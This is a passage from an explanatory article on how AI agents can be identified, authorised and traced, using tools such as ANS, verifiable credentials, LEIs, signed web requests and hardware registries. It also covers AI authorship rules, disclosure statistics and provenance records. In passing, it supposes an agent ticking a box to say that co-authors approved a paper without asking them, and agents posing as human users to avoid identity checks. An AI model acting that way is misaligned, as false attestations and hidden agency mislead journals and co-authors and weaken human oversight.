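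The existing proposals probably would not have identified this operator. Chan and colleagues' identifiers come from companies that run agents for other people, but this operator ran the agent themselves. An AICID would have pointed to a human, but only if the operator had chosen to register. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and oblige platforms to enforce this. GitHub could, for instance, require a verified owner for every agent's account, although an operator could evade this by presenting the agent as a human user.

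Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. The operator could still restart the agent from the same files under another name.

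## How do the proposed identity systems for AI agents work?

All of the proposed systems use public-key signatures, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the key. Some link an agent to an internet domain or a registered company. Others link it to a physical chip, or only to a digital key that its operator created.

Suppose that Maria Silva's dataset paper is finished and she asks the company's agent, which the company runs at papers.example.com, to submit it to a journal. What could the journal learn from each system?

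### Signatures and certificates

An agent that signs its messages has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key is the pair 3 and 33 and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the agent calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A journal that receives the message calculates 16³, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, so the signature matches. If someone had changed the message to 5, the check would have failed. A forger could work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody can split numbers of the size that current systems recommend.

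A valid signature shows that the sender has the private key, but not who the sender is. To identify the sender, the journal needs a certificate, which is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, signed by somebody the journal already trusts. Browsers use certificates to check websites. To stop an eavesdropper from reusing an old signature, the journal can send the agent a new random number to sign each time.

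### Names tied to internet domains

Agent Name Service (ANS) gives each agent a name that includes a domain its operator controls. Silva's agent might be ans://v1.0.0.papers.example.com, where 1.0.0 is its version number. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out how registration works. (Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names.)

1. The company sends a registration authority the domain, the version number, a public key and at least one web address where others can reach the agent.
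2. The authority asks the company to publish a particular value on the domain. Only someone who controls the domain can do this, and ordinary websites pass the same test to get their certificates.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate that names the exact version of the agent. The domain also has an ordinary web certificate, which stays the same when the version changes.
4. The authority enters the registration in a public log.
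5. The authority then sends the identity certificate to the company, which adds records to its domain that point to the log entry.

The log is a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who saved an earlier final hash can detect the change. To prove that one entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes. That is about 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion, so the check stays quick as the log grows.

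When the agent contacts the journal, it presents its identity certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to show that it has the matching key. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking. At Bronze, the checker confirms only that the certificate is valid. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records, and at Gold it looks up the registration in the log as well. The levels describe how thorough the check was, so two journals could reach different levels for the same agent.

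To retire the agent, the company asks the authority to revoke its registration. The authority cancels the identity certificate and adds the revocation to the log. It must also revoke the registration if it finds that the domain has passed to a new operator.

Every change to the agent's software or configuration requires a new version number and a new certificate, so Silva could see from the log that the company had replaced the model on day 11. Courtney and colleagues let the old and new versions run side by side and set no deadline for retiring the old one, but GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes automatically revoking the old one after 24 to 72 hours.

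ANS does not fully solve either of the problems its designers use to justify it. In their first example, a company's payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has set up a lookalike domain with a valid web certificate. The attacker could also register that domain with ANS. To detect the fraud, the payment agent would need better evidence of who owns the domain, such as a company identifier, which is optional in an ANS registration.

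In the second example, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS shows "which version was declared and when", but the authority does not inspect the software. If the supplier changes the model without registering a new version, its certificate stays valid. Courtney and colleagues leave technical proof of what is running to future work.

When the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced its plans for the Agent Name Service (ANS) in June, it promised that users could verify an agent's permissions and check whether its code had changed. The ANS specification does not provide for either. According to the ANS website, applications "still decide what a peer may do".

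ANS is further along than most of its rivals. GoDaddy had it running months before the Linux Foundation became involved, according to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software. The Linux Foundation took it on as a project on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations. A technical steering committee now oversees the specification (Sugue, 2026, *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI*).

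One organisation may still run both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge entries. Courtney and colleagues suggest publishing the log's final hash on an outside ledger to make forgery harder.

### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

An operator can also create an identifier without asking any authority. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that leads to a document listing the holder's public keys. For example, did:web:papers.example.com leads to a file on papers.example.com. Other DIDs contain the key itself. Some systems, such as ERC-8004, record agents' identifiers on a blockchain.

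Creating a DID can take less than a second and cost nothing, so it says very little about the agent. The useful information comes from verifiable credentials that others issue to it. The process goes like this:

1. The company creates a key pair and a DID for its agent.
2. Silva's hospital checks the company and signs a credential stating that the agent with this DID may handle the hospital's manuscripts until the end of the year.
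3. The agent sends the credential to the journal and signs a random number with its own key, to show that the credential belongs to it.
4. The journal looks up the hospital's public key, checks both signatures and the expiry date, and consults the hospital's list of revoked credentials.
5. If the hospital stops using the company, it adds the credential to that list.

After the hospital revokes the credential, the agent keeps its DID but can no longer show that it works for the hospital. However, a journal that doesn't check the revocation list would still accept the credential until it expired.

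KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, applies this approach to agents. Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, donated the framework to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance. At level 1, organisations keep the identifiers and login tokens they already use, so a company could claim to conform to KYA-OS without using DIDs. Level 2 adds DIDs, credentials for delegation and support for revocation. Level 3 adds permanent audit records and requires both sides to support KYA-OS.

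The foundation promotes KYA-OS as a way for organisations to verify each other's agents without any prior arrangement. The journal could check the signature this way, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the organisation that signed, which is also a weakness of ORCID's trust markers. The journal may recognise a large hospital, but it would have no basis for trusting an unfamiliar company that vouches for its own agent.

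The evidence that KYA-OS works comes mostly from its backers. According to the foundation, verified agents completed purchases in early demonstrations while the seller checked the agent, the buyer and the permission. Vouched demonstrated the framework, then called MCP-I, to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. W3C's minutes of 7 April 2026 record that the group had begun enforcing a ban on non-human agents on its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to a person.

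### Agents linked to a registered company

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies and other organisations apart. GLEIF, which oversees the system, has developed the vLEI, a version that computers can verify through a chain of signatures.

1. The company applies for an LEI, and the issuer checks its details against official records, such as a business register.
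2. An organisation that GLEIF has authorised checks who represents the company and signs its vLEI credential.
3. The company signs another credential for its agent.
4. When the agent presents its credentials, the journal follows the signatures back from the agent to the company, from the company to the issuer, and from the issuer to GLEIF.

If the agent misbehaves, the company can revoke the agent's credential. If the company loses its own vLEI, a journal that checks the whole chain will reject all the company's agents. GLEIF's September 2026 paper presents this as essential for agents that make payments. McConvey describes the model as showing who sent an agent, what the agent may do and for how long.

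The chain gives the journal a legal entity to complain to or sue, which a domain name alone may not. Inventing a new owner also costs more, because somebody has to register another company. But the company can create any number of agents under one LEI, and a paper mill can be a properly registered company. LEIs are also meant for organisations, so Silva's hospital could get one, but she could not get one simply as a researcher.

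The systems can work together. An ANS registration can include an LEI, and Courtney and colleagues point out that this would let others combine the records of agents that one company runs under several domains.

### Signed web requests

Many websites want to know which automated programs visit them, but not necessarily who sent them. A program normally includes its name in each request, but anyone can give a false one. Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a signature.

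The company publishes its public keys at a standard address on its website. The agent uses a matching private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the signature's expiry time. The request also includes the address of the public keys. The journal's system fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides whether to let the agent in. If somebody steals the private key, the company removes the public key from its site. The journal can also block the company's agents by refusing requests signed with the company's keys.

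Websites can check an agent's signature automatically on every request, which makes signatures useful for managing traffic. A draft under discussion in the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adds a "Signature Agent Card", on which operators can state an agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. A signature shows that these statements come from the operator, but not that they are true.

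The journal would learn that the request came from the company behind papers.example.com, but not that Silva was the customer. It also would not learn which of the company's thousand running copies had sent the request, unless the company used a separate key for each.

### Identities tied to hardware

In every system so far, an operator with one domain or company can create new agent identities almost for free. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes making identities scarce by tying each one to a physical device. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

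Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Each chip has its own key and a certificate from its manufacturer. In an earlier version of the proposal, from April 2026, Drake describes how an agent would register with a TPM.

1. The agent sends the chip's certificate to a registrar.
2. The registrar checks that the certificate comes from a recognised manufacturer, and asks a central registry whether the chip already backs another identity.
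3. The registrar encrypts a secret that only this chip can decrypt.
4. The agent uses the chip to decrypt the secret and sends it back, which shows that it has access to the chip.
5. The registrar creates a permanent identifier for the agent.

When the agent later contacts the journal, it uses its key to get a signed token from the registrar. The journal checks the registrar's signature and the level of assurance stated in the token.

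The April version was advertised as requiring a separate physical device for each identity. By October, Drake had limited this claim to the top two of five tiers, which use TPMs and certain USB security keys. The other tiers include virtual chips, which a cloud company can create in software, and ordinary software keys. This limitation is serious because many agents run in the cloud and may have no physical chip of their own to register.

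Even in the top tiers, only money limits how many identities someone can create. If a suitable security key costs $50, a fraudster could create 94 identities, the number of fake reviewers that OpenReview found, for $4,700. A large company could easily afford that, but the expense might matter to a paper mill, which can now get email addresses for almost nothing.

Drake's proposal is also unusual in that nobody can revoke an agent's identity, which Drake compares to a birth certificate. A registrar can disable a lost or stolen device, and an operator with a registered backup device can keep the identity. A journal that no longer trusts the agent can refuse its requests but cannot have it removed from the registry.

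This permanence makes whitewashing harder, because the operator can't register the same chip under a new identity. It would also prevent an honest buyer of a second-hand computer from using its chip to register a new agent.

Drake rejects domain names as a basis for lasting identity because they expire and somebody else can then register them. A chip does not have this problem, but it identifies the computer, not the software. If the company replaced the model on the same machine, the agent's identity would stay the same, whereas ANS would require a new version.

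In April, the system had a little over 20 test identities. Drake's own company ran the registrar, and also the email service and chat platform that accepted its identities.

### How delegation works

Once the journal has identified an agent, it still has to check whether Silva sent it. Courtney and colleagues have an ANS agent prove its identity with a certificate and carry the user's permission in a separate token. KYA-OS puts the permission in a signed credential. Either way, the permission has to state who gave it, who received it, what it allows and when it ends.

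Suppose Silva allows the agent to submit one manuscript to one journal by Friday. The agent then hires a formatting service, which uses a tool to convert the figures.

| Granted by | Granted to | What it allows | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | The company's agent | Read and submit this manuscript to this journal | Friday, 17:00 |
| The company's agent | The formatting service | Read this manuscript | Wednesday, 18:00 |
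| The formatting service | The figure tool | Read the manuscript's figures | Wednesday, 15:00 |

Each grant may permit only actions that the previous grant permitted, and it may not end later than that grant. Anyone checking the figure tool's authority would start with Silva's signature, check that each recipient signed the next grant, and compare the permissions and end times at every step. If the formatting service tried to submit the paper, the journal would refuse, because nobody had given the service permission to submit.

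Current systems often cannot check the whole chain of delegation. OAuth, the sign-in standard that ORCID uses, handles a single step of delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it lacks a way to link several steps. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, explains that the rule against widening authority often depends on the token issuer's policy. An outsider can't confirm from the token that the issuer followed the rule. This matters most between organisations, because the journal may have no agreement with the company that issued the token.

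Another individual draft, *Agent Identity Protocol*, combines DIDs with signed chains of delegation. But a chain is useful only if the journal and every party in the chain use compatible formats.

If Silva changes her mind on Tuesday, she can revoke her grant, and every later grant should fail with it. But the figure tool's host will detect the revocation only if it checks that her grant is still valid. If it doesn't check, grants that expire soon limit the damage.

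An agent's token can also be stolen. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that many agents carry "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Systems can avoid this by tying each token to a key, so that a thief would need both.

A grant also can't express everything that Silva wants. She can permit the agent to submit a particular file, but "submit it if the statistics are sound" requires judgement, which a signature can't verify. Otsuka and colleagues list five problems that current technology does not solve, including how to verify that an agent's actions match its user's intention. Silva could instead approve every step herself, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

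### The standards bodies in late 2026

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026 and found that none covered an agent's whole life cycle. They rated only WIMSE and SPIFFE, two related efforts to give running programs short-lived identities, as ready for use. These identities can show that a request comes from a recognised program, but not what the program will do next or is permitted to do.

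At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November, the WIMSE and OAuth working groups discussed the unsettled question of software and instance identifiers in a joint session. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates another agent to do part of a task, and expects deciding what information to pass on to be at least as hard as building the technology.

The same November meeting included an exploratory session on AUDIT, a proposed effort to make agents' actions traceable. Kühlewind (2026) had requested such a session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined that request on 6 July. These sessions help participants decide whether to form a working group, so AUDIT was still a long way from being a standard.

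*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft written for the effort, aims to let investigators reconstruct every step from a user's request to the final action, including each delegation. In an email to the OAuth group, Kühlewind and a colleague acknowledged that this would probably depend on OAuth's own work on delegation.

NIST was at a similarly early stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked organisations basic questions, such as what they used agents for and which risks worried them, to help plan a demonstration project. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026), who leads NIST's work on digital identity, reported that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

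In its August post, NIST argues that existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, are the right foundation for agents. Otsuka and colleagues want designers to start from first principles. NIST seems right about agents inside one company, because the company can control every account and require short-lived credentials. The case for new work is stronger when authority passes through several organisations, and NIST cites specifications still in development for this case.

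NIST also concedes that consumers' agents are harder to deal with, because many people give an agent their password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, was looking at ways to give agents their own login credentials and link them to a user. NIST described that work as "still in early phases".

### One submission, check by check

Now suppose the journal supports all of these systems. The company's agent connects on Thursday with Silva's manuscript, and the journal makes six checks.

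1. It verifies the signature on the web request. The request came from someone with a key listed at papers.example.com, but the journal does not yet know who owns that domain.
2. It looks up the agent in the ANS log. The owner of the domain registered this version, and nobody has revoked it. The software that is running could still be different.
3. It follows the company's vLEI back to GLEIF. The journal now has a legal entity to hold responsible, but no evidence that the company does good work or that Silva is its customer.
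4. It checks the hardware token. The agent runs in the cloud on a virtual chip, so the token does not stop the company from creating a thousand more identities.
5. It checks Silva's grant, which allows this agent to submit to this journal until Friday. The journal has to link the key on the grant to Silva, so it asks her to sign in to ORCID and approve the submission. That shows she controls the account. Whether she is really the cardiologist Maria Silva depends on the identity checks that journals already struggle with.
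6. It compares the manuscript's hash with the one in the grant. They match, so nobody has changed the file since Silva approved it. She may not have read it.

The submission passes even though helper 17 has recorded 250 patients' heights in the wrong units, and it would pass whether the company's other work was excellent or terrible. The agent may also have ticked a box to confirm that every co-author approved the paper, without asking any of them. Its signature would prove that it ticked the box, which could help an investigator later, but not that the co-authors had approved.

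These checks don't measure competence or honesty, and their designers mostly don't claim that they do. Courtney and colleagues leave security audits and records of past behaviour to other organisations. Drake also separates identity from conduct, and warns that even the highest hardware tier doesn't show how a new identity will behave.

An agent could also avoid the first four checks by logging in with Silva's password. The journal would probably see an ordinary submission from a human author and have no reason to ask for an agent's credentials. A paper mill would have a strong incentive to do this with its own invented authors. The systems can help a company show that its agent is acting for Silva, but they can't force a company to disclose that it is using an agent.

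### The five systems compared

| System | Who issues the identity | What it proves | Cost of a new identity | Revocation | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority | Control of a domain, and which version the operator declared | Almost nothing under a domain the operator already has; otherwise the price of a domain | The authority cancels the certificate and logs it | GoDaddy runs it; specifications are drafts |
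| DIDs with credentials, such as KYA-OS | The operator creates the DID; others issue credentials | Control of a key, and that an issuer made certain statements | Almost nothing for the DID; credentials depend on the issuer | The issuer withdraws the credential; the DID may remain | KYA-OS has been through demonstrations, mainly by its backers |
| Verifiable LEI | An issuer authorised by GLEIF, then the company | A link to a registered organisation | An organisation and an LEI for the first agent; almost nothing for more | The company or an issuer withdraws a credential | GLEIF proposed its use for payment agents in September |
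| Web Bot Auth | The operator publishes its own keys | That a request came from someone with a key listed on a website | Almost nothing with an existing website | The operator removes the key, or a site blocks it | An IETF working group is discussing drafts |
| Drake's hardware registry | A registrar, after a check with a central registry | Access to a particular device, in the top two tiers | One device in the top two tiers; almost nothing in the lowest | A registrar can disable a device, but nobody can revoke the identity | Individual draft; just over 20 test identities in April |

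## How can an AI agent's part in a work be credited and traced?

After a journal has identified an agent, it still has to decide whether to name the agent in the byline. A byline gives both credit and responsibility, but an agent may do most of the work and still be unable to take responsibility for it, so credit and responsibility need separate treatment. Provenance is also a separate matter, because a good record of what the agent did helps people trace an error no matter who gets the credit.

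### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
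- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy

An agent can often meet the first two criteria, but not the fourth. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's current *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should not list AI tools as authors, since no such tool can be "responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Authors must describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI, and an editor may treat a failure to do so as misconduct. ICMJE also tells authors, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, not to cite an AI tool as the author of a source.

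The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in every field, gave two more reasons for the same rule (COPE, 2023). An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement for its journals (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

ORCID's terms of use similarly allow only individuals to register, each on their own behalf, so an agent cannot hold an iD and its operator cannot register one for it. The AICID proposed by Vidal and Monperrus would give agents an identifier of their own.

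The rule works well when a person has supervised the agent closely. If a reader finds impossible heights in Maria Silva's patient dataset, the journal can ask her to explain them and, if necessary, contact her hospital. It could also ask the agent and might get a plausible answer, but the agent has nothing to lose if the answer is wrong.

The rule works less well when the person did very little. Suppose somebody types a one-line request, reads the resulting paper and submits it. The agent fails ICMJE's fourth condition and the person may fail the first, so there may be nobody who qualifies as an author. In an interview by Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, the philosopher accepts that some texts will have no author. Nyholm argues that people's claim to authorship weakens as they leave more to AI, and that it makes little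 sense to call the AI the author instead.

*AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) defines the author as the person who can answer for the text. Bjerre was responding to the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, who had said that an entrepreneur did not write his own autobiography because he had used AI. In Bjerre's view, the entrepreneur could still be the author, provided he understood the text and could judge, change and defend it.

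Bjerre's definition is easier for a journal to apply, because an editor can question an author about a paper but cannot measure how much of the work each contributor did. But it lets people take full credit for an agent's ideas. Nyholm's view avoids this but may leave nobody to answer for a false result. A journal could address this by naming a guarantor, who takes responsibility for a paper without necessarily claiming to have written it. Some medical journals already name a guarantor, though normally it is one of the authors.

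### Claude, OpenAI and the Leiden Declaration

Companies that publish research on their own websites do not have to follow journals' authorship rules. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) instead calls for credit and responsibility to stay with human beings. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

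The best reason to list Claude as an author is accuracy. If a model worked out most of a proof, a byline with only human names credits those people with ideas they did not have. But "Claude" covers many versions and a huge number of running copies, so the name alone does not identify what did the work. A note on contributions could give the exact version without making it an author. A product name in a byline also advertises the product. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, recommends that authors describe what their tools did instead of promoting a particular product.

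Unlike a model, a company can correct a paper, declare its interests and be taken to court. Its name may also suit a result that came from many employees and thousands of agents, where any short list of people would be arbitrary. But readers can't tell from a company's name who chose the problem, who checked the proof or whom to ask about a doubtful step, even though ICMJE expects authors to know which of their co-authors was responsible for each part of the work.

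The declaration argues for human credit on the grounds that models draw on published mathematics, often without citing it, so crediting the model would hide the people whose ideas it combined. Bachman replies in *The Leiden Declaration* that human credit will shrink anyway, because mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly but not the earlier results on which those depend. As more AI proofs build on other AI proofs, the human work will drop out of the citations even if every byline is human. The declaration's other advice addresses this problem better than its rule on bylines. It asks authors to search actively for the sources behind an AI tool's output, and to state in the paper when they could not find them.

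Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?* describes a compromise in a February 2026 preprint by four physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, which listed Weil "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This gives readers a person to contact. But a database that groups papers by author would add the preprint to Weil's publications, although he is listed because of what the model did.

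Guo proposes a stricter test for human credit. Evaluators would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem or finding the decisive idea. This would discourage people from claiming credit for an agent's routine work. But because the tools improve quickly, a proof that deserves credit in March might deserve none by September, so evaluators would have to agree on a date for the comparison.

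In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematics departments to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring, and less on who published what first. Bylines would then matter less, which would reduce the temptation to take credit for an agent's work. Readers would still need to know who is responsible for a paper.

### Venues that accept AI authors

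A few venues have reversed the journals' rule. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford University researchers organised in October 2025, required an AI system as first author, with people as co-authors. AI systems wrote the first reviews, and human experts then assessed the leading papers. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions.

Each paper came with a checklist that graded how much AI had contributed to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. The grades ran from A, for work done almost entirely (at least 95 per cent) by people, to D, for work done almost entirely by AI. The checklist is more informative than a byline because it grades each part separately, so a paper could get an A for its hypothesis and a D for its writing. But the participants supplied the grades, and the organisers had no log to check them against.

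The preprint server aiXiv, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts papers and research proposals from people and AI systems. Language models review the submissions and vote on them. An AI system can submit through a programming interface without a person handling each paper. That makes it more important to record who operates the system, because a reader who finds an error may otherwise have nobody to contact.

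Both venues give agents the credit that journals deny them. Neither has solved the problem of responsibility, and Agents4Science relied on human co-authors to take responsibility for the work, much as a journal would.

### How many authors disclose their use of AI?

Most journals let authors use AI if they disclose it, so the system relies on authors to disclose. Several people have counted how many do. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports an analysis by researchers at Peking University. Abrishami (2026), working for the research group Epoch AI, counted acknowledgements of AI use in mathematics in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* and in biology in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new preprint in two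 fields of mathematics over five days.

| Papers | When | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 research papers (Peking University) | Since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Manuscripts sent to JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| Manuscripts sent to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Biology preprints (Abrishami) | Undated | 17%, language models only |
| Mathematics preprints (Abrishami) | April 2026 | 4% |
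| Mathematics preprints (Abrishami) | August 2026 | 25% |
| 152 preprints in two fields of mathematics (De Bie) | 14–18 September 2026 | 40% |

The true rate of AI use is much higher than the disclosed rate, at least in medicine. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports that figure for papers published in December 2025. Some authors who didn't disclose AI use had probably used it only to improve their English, which many journals don't require them to mention. But only about one author in thirty disclosed AI use to JAMA Network journals, which require disclosure.

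Policies do not seem to have reduced the use of AI either. Bu and He, whose research is described in The Scientist, examined more than a million papers and found about as much suspected AI text in journals with a policy as in those without one. Their method could not distinguish text that AI had polished from text it had written outright. Most of the policies allow some use of AI, so this result is weaker evidence against them than the low disclosure rates are.

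The Peking University study suggests that authors fear stigma. They also have little reason to expect that anyone will catch them. SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, made disclosure compulsory. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026), who sat on the committee that chose the papers, reports judging at least 12 of 42 assigned submissions to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of these a good score after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from authors who admitted that they had never read it and wanted to see whether it would get past the referees.

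Kretschmer blames the rule's wording, which was so vague that people who broke it rarely faced a penalty and most who followed it gave too little detail to help a reviewer. This is one reviewer's experience, but it resembles what happened with ORCID, where mandates led people to register but not to keep useful records.

Disclosure in mathematics has nevertheless risen quickly, to about half of new papers by late November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Attitudes seem to have changed faster than journal policies, since preprint authors were already adding statements when De Bie reported that Springer would require them by the end of the year. The statements vary a great deal. In De Bie's sample, 35 per cent of papers reported using AI for the mathematics itself, while Abrishami found that only 6 per cent of August's preprints credited it with a substantial contribution. Both can be right,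 because the first figure includes smaller uses, such as checking a lemma.

### What should a disclosure contain?

De Bie wants authors to name the model, the theorem or section they used it on, and whether it explored ideas, wrote proofs or checked them. Guo wants the public statement to list functions, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without naming the product. Knowing the functions is enough to judge the human contribution. But if someone later discovers a fault in a model, they need the model and version to find every paper that might contain the same mistake.

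The *mathAIdisclose* package on CTAN makes detailed disclosures of AI use easier to write in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians use. It links each disclosure to a particular theorem, lemma or definition, and prints it as a footnote or in a list at the end of the paper. A reader could see, for instance, that a model had proved Lemma 4, and check that proof more carefully.

Such statements are hard to collect automatically if they are only in the text. De Bie had to open all 152 papers by hand. A journal could put the same information in the article's metadata, with separate fields for the tool, its version, the task and the person who checked the result. Anyone searching a database could then find every paper that used a faulty version of a tool, much as they can already use an ORCID iD to find every paper by one author.

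Many journals already publish one kind of structured statement, based on CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that includes data curation, software, supervision and writing the original draft. Suppose Silva has a co-author, a statistician called Tomás Reis, and the company's agent curated the data and wrote the first draft. Silva would be listed under "conceptualization" and "supervision", and Reis under "validation". If the journal lists only people, Silva must either claim the agent's two roles or leave them blank. Listing the agent under those roles, with a note that Silva is responsible for its work, would be more accurate and would not make it an author.

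Programmers have a simpler method. They can credit an AI tool in the commit message, the short note saved with each change in the version-control system Git. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author unless the user turns this off. The Linux kernel project has a stricter convention. An "Assisted-by" label in the message names the AI tool and its version, and a separate "Signed-off-by" label certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a person may add the second label, and that person takes responsibility for the change.

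The kernel's rule records provenance and responsibility on separate lines, which a byline cannot do. It still depends on programmers telling the truth, since anyone can delete the provenance line before submitting.

### A provenance record for Silva's paper

PROV, a standard that W3C published in 2013, can record the order in which people and tools worked and which version of a file each of them used. A list of roles does not show this. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a draft. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. PROV's "agent" is broader than an AI agent and includes Silva herself.

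The standard also defines relations between these elements. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, an activity *was associated with* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. The record for Silva's paper might look like this:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent | Acting on behalf of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data, days 1–14 | Hospital's 10,000 patient records | Cleaned records | Company's agent; new model from day 11 | Silva |
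| Convert heights, day 15 | Cleaned records 4,001–4,250 | Converted records 4,001–4,250 | Helper 17 | Company's agent |
| Check a sample, day 17 | 20 converted records | Note of the check | Reis | – |
| Draft the paper, day 18 | All converted records, note of the check | Draft | Company's agent, new model | Silva |
| Revise and approve, day 21 | Draft | Final paper | Silva and Reis | – |

The full record would have 39 more rows for the other helpers. If a reader reports an impossible height for patient 4,100, Silva can trace the published value back through the rows to helper 17 and its 250 records.

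The record also helps explain why nobody noticed the error. Reis checked 20 of the 10,000 records. If he chose them at random, there was about a 60 per cent chance that none came from helper 17's batch. An editor could reasonably conclude that the check was too small, and that Silva and Reis should have tested automatically for implausible heights.

PROV's use of "responsibility" could cause confusion because the standard allows software to bear some responsibility. In this record, the word means only that helper 17 carried out the conversion. Silva and Reis remain responsible to the journal.

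### What does a signature prove?

Anybody who can edit this record could remove helper 17 from it. A signature prevents undetected changes. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a digital file such as a photograph, a video or a PDF. It works roughly as follows:

1. A program lists statements about the file, for example that a person created it, that an AI model edited it, and which earlier files went into it.
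2. The program calculates a hash of the file's contents and adds it to the list.
3. The program's maker or user signs the list with a private key and attaches a certificate.
4. A reader's software checks the signature and certificate, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If the company signs the final dataset this way, readers can confirm that it was signed with the company's key and that nobody has since changed the data or the statements, but not that the statements were true. The signature would still be valid if the company signed a statement that Reis checked 2,000 records when he had checked 20.

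A signature does not show that the record is complete either. If the company never logged the helpers, it could sign a record showing one agent doing everything. Linking each log entry to the previous one by a hash would reveal that someone had later removed an entry, but not that an event was never recorded. Anyone can also strip the whole C2PA record from a file, so a missing record does not show that a person made the file without AI.

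A timestamp from an independent service adds evidence that the record existed by a certain date. If the company had obtained one each evening, it could not have rewritten the log after the reader complained. Timestamps matter most when two parties disagree about who had an idea first.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The proof shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, set out both sides of the dispute that began the same day.

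Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of a line of research from their unpublished work and rushed to follow it. He was also concerned that OpenAI might have used private material from Codex, its coding tool. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pushed to remove Alpöge from the author list because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

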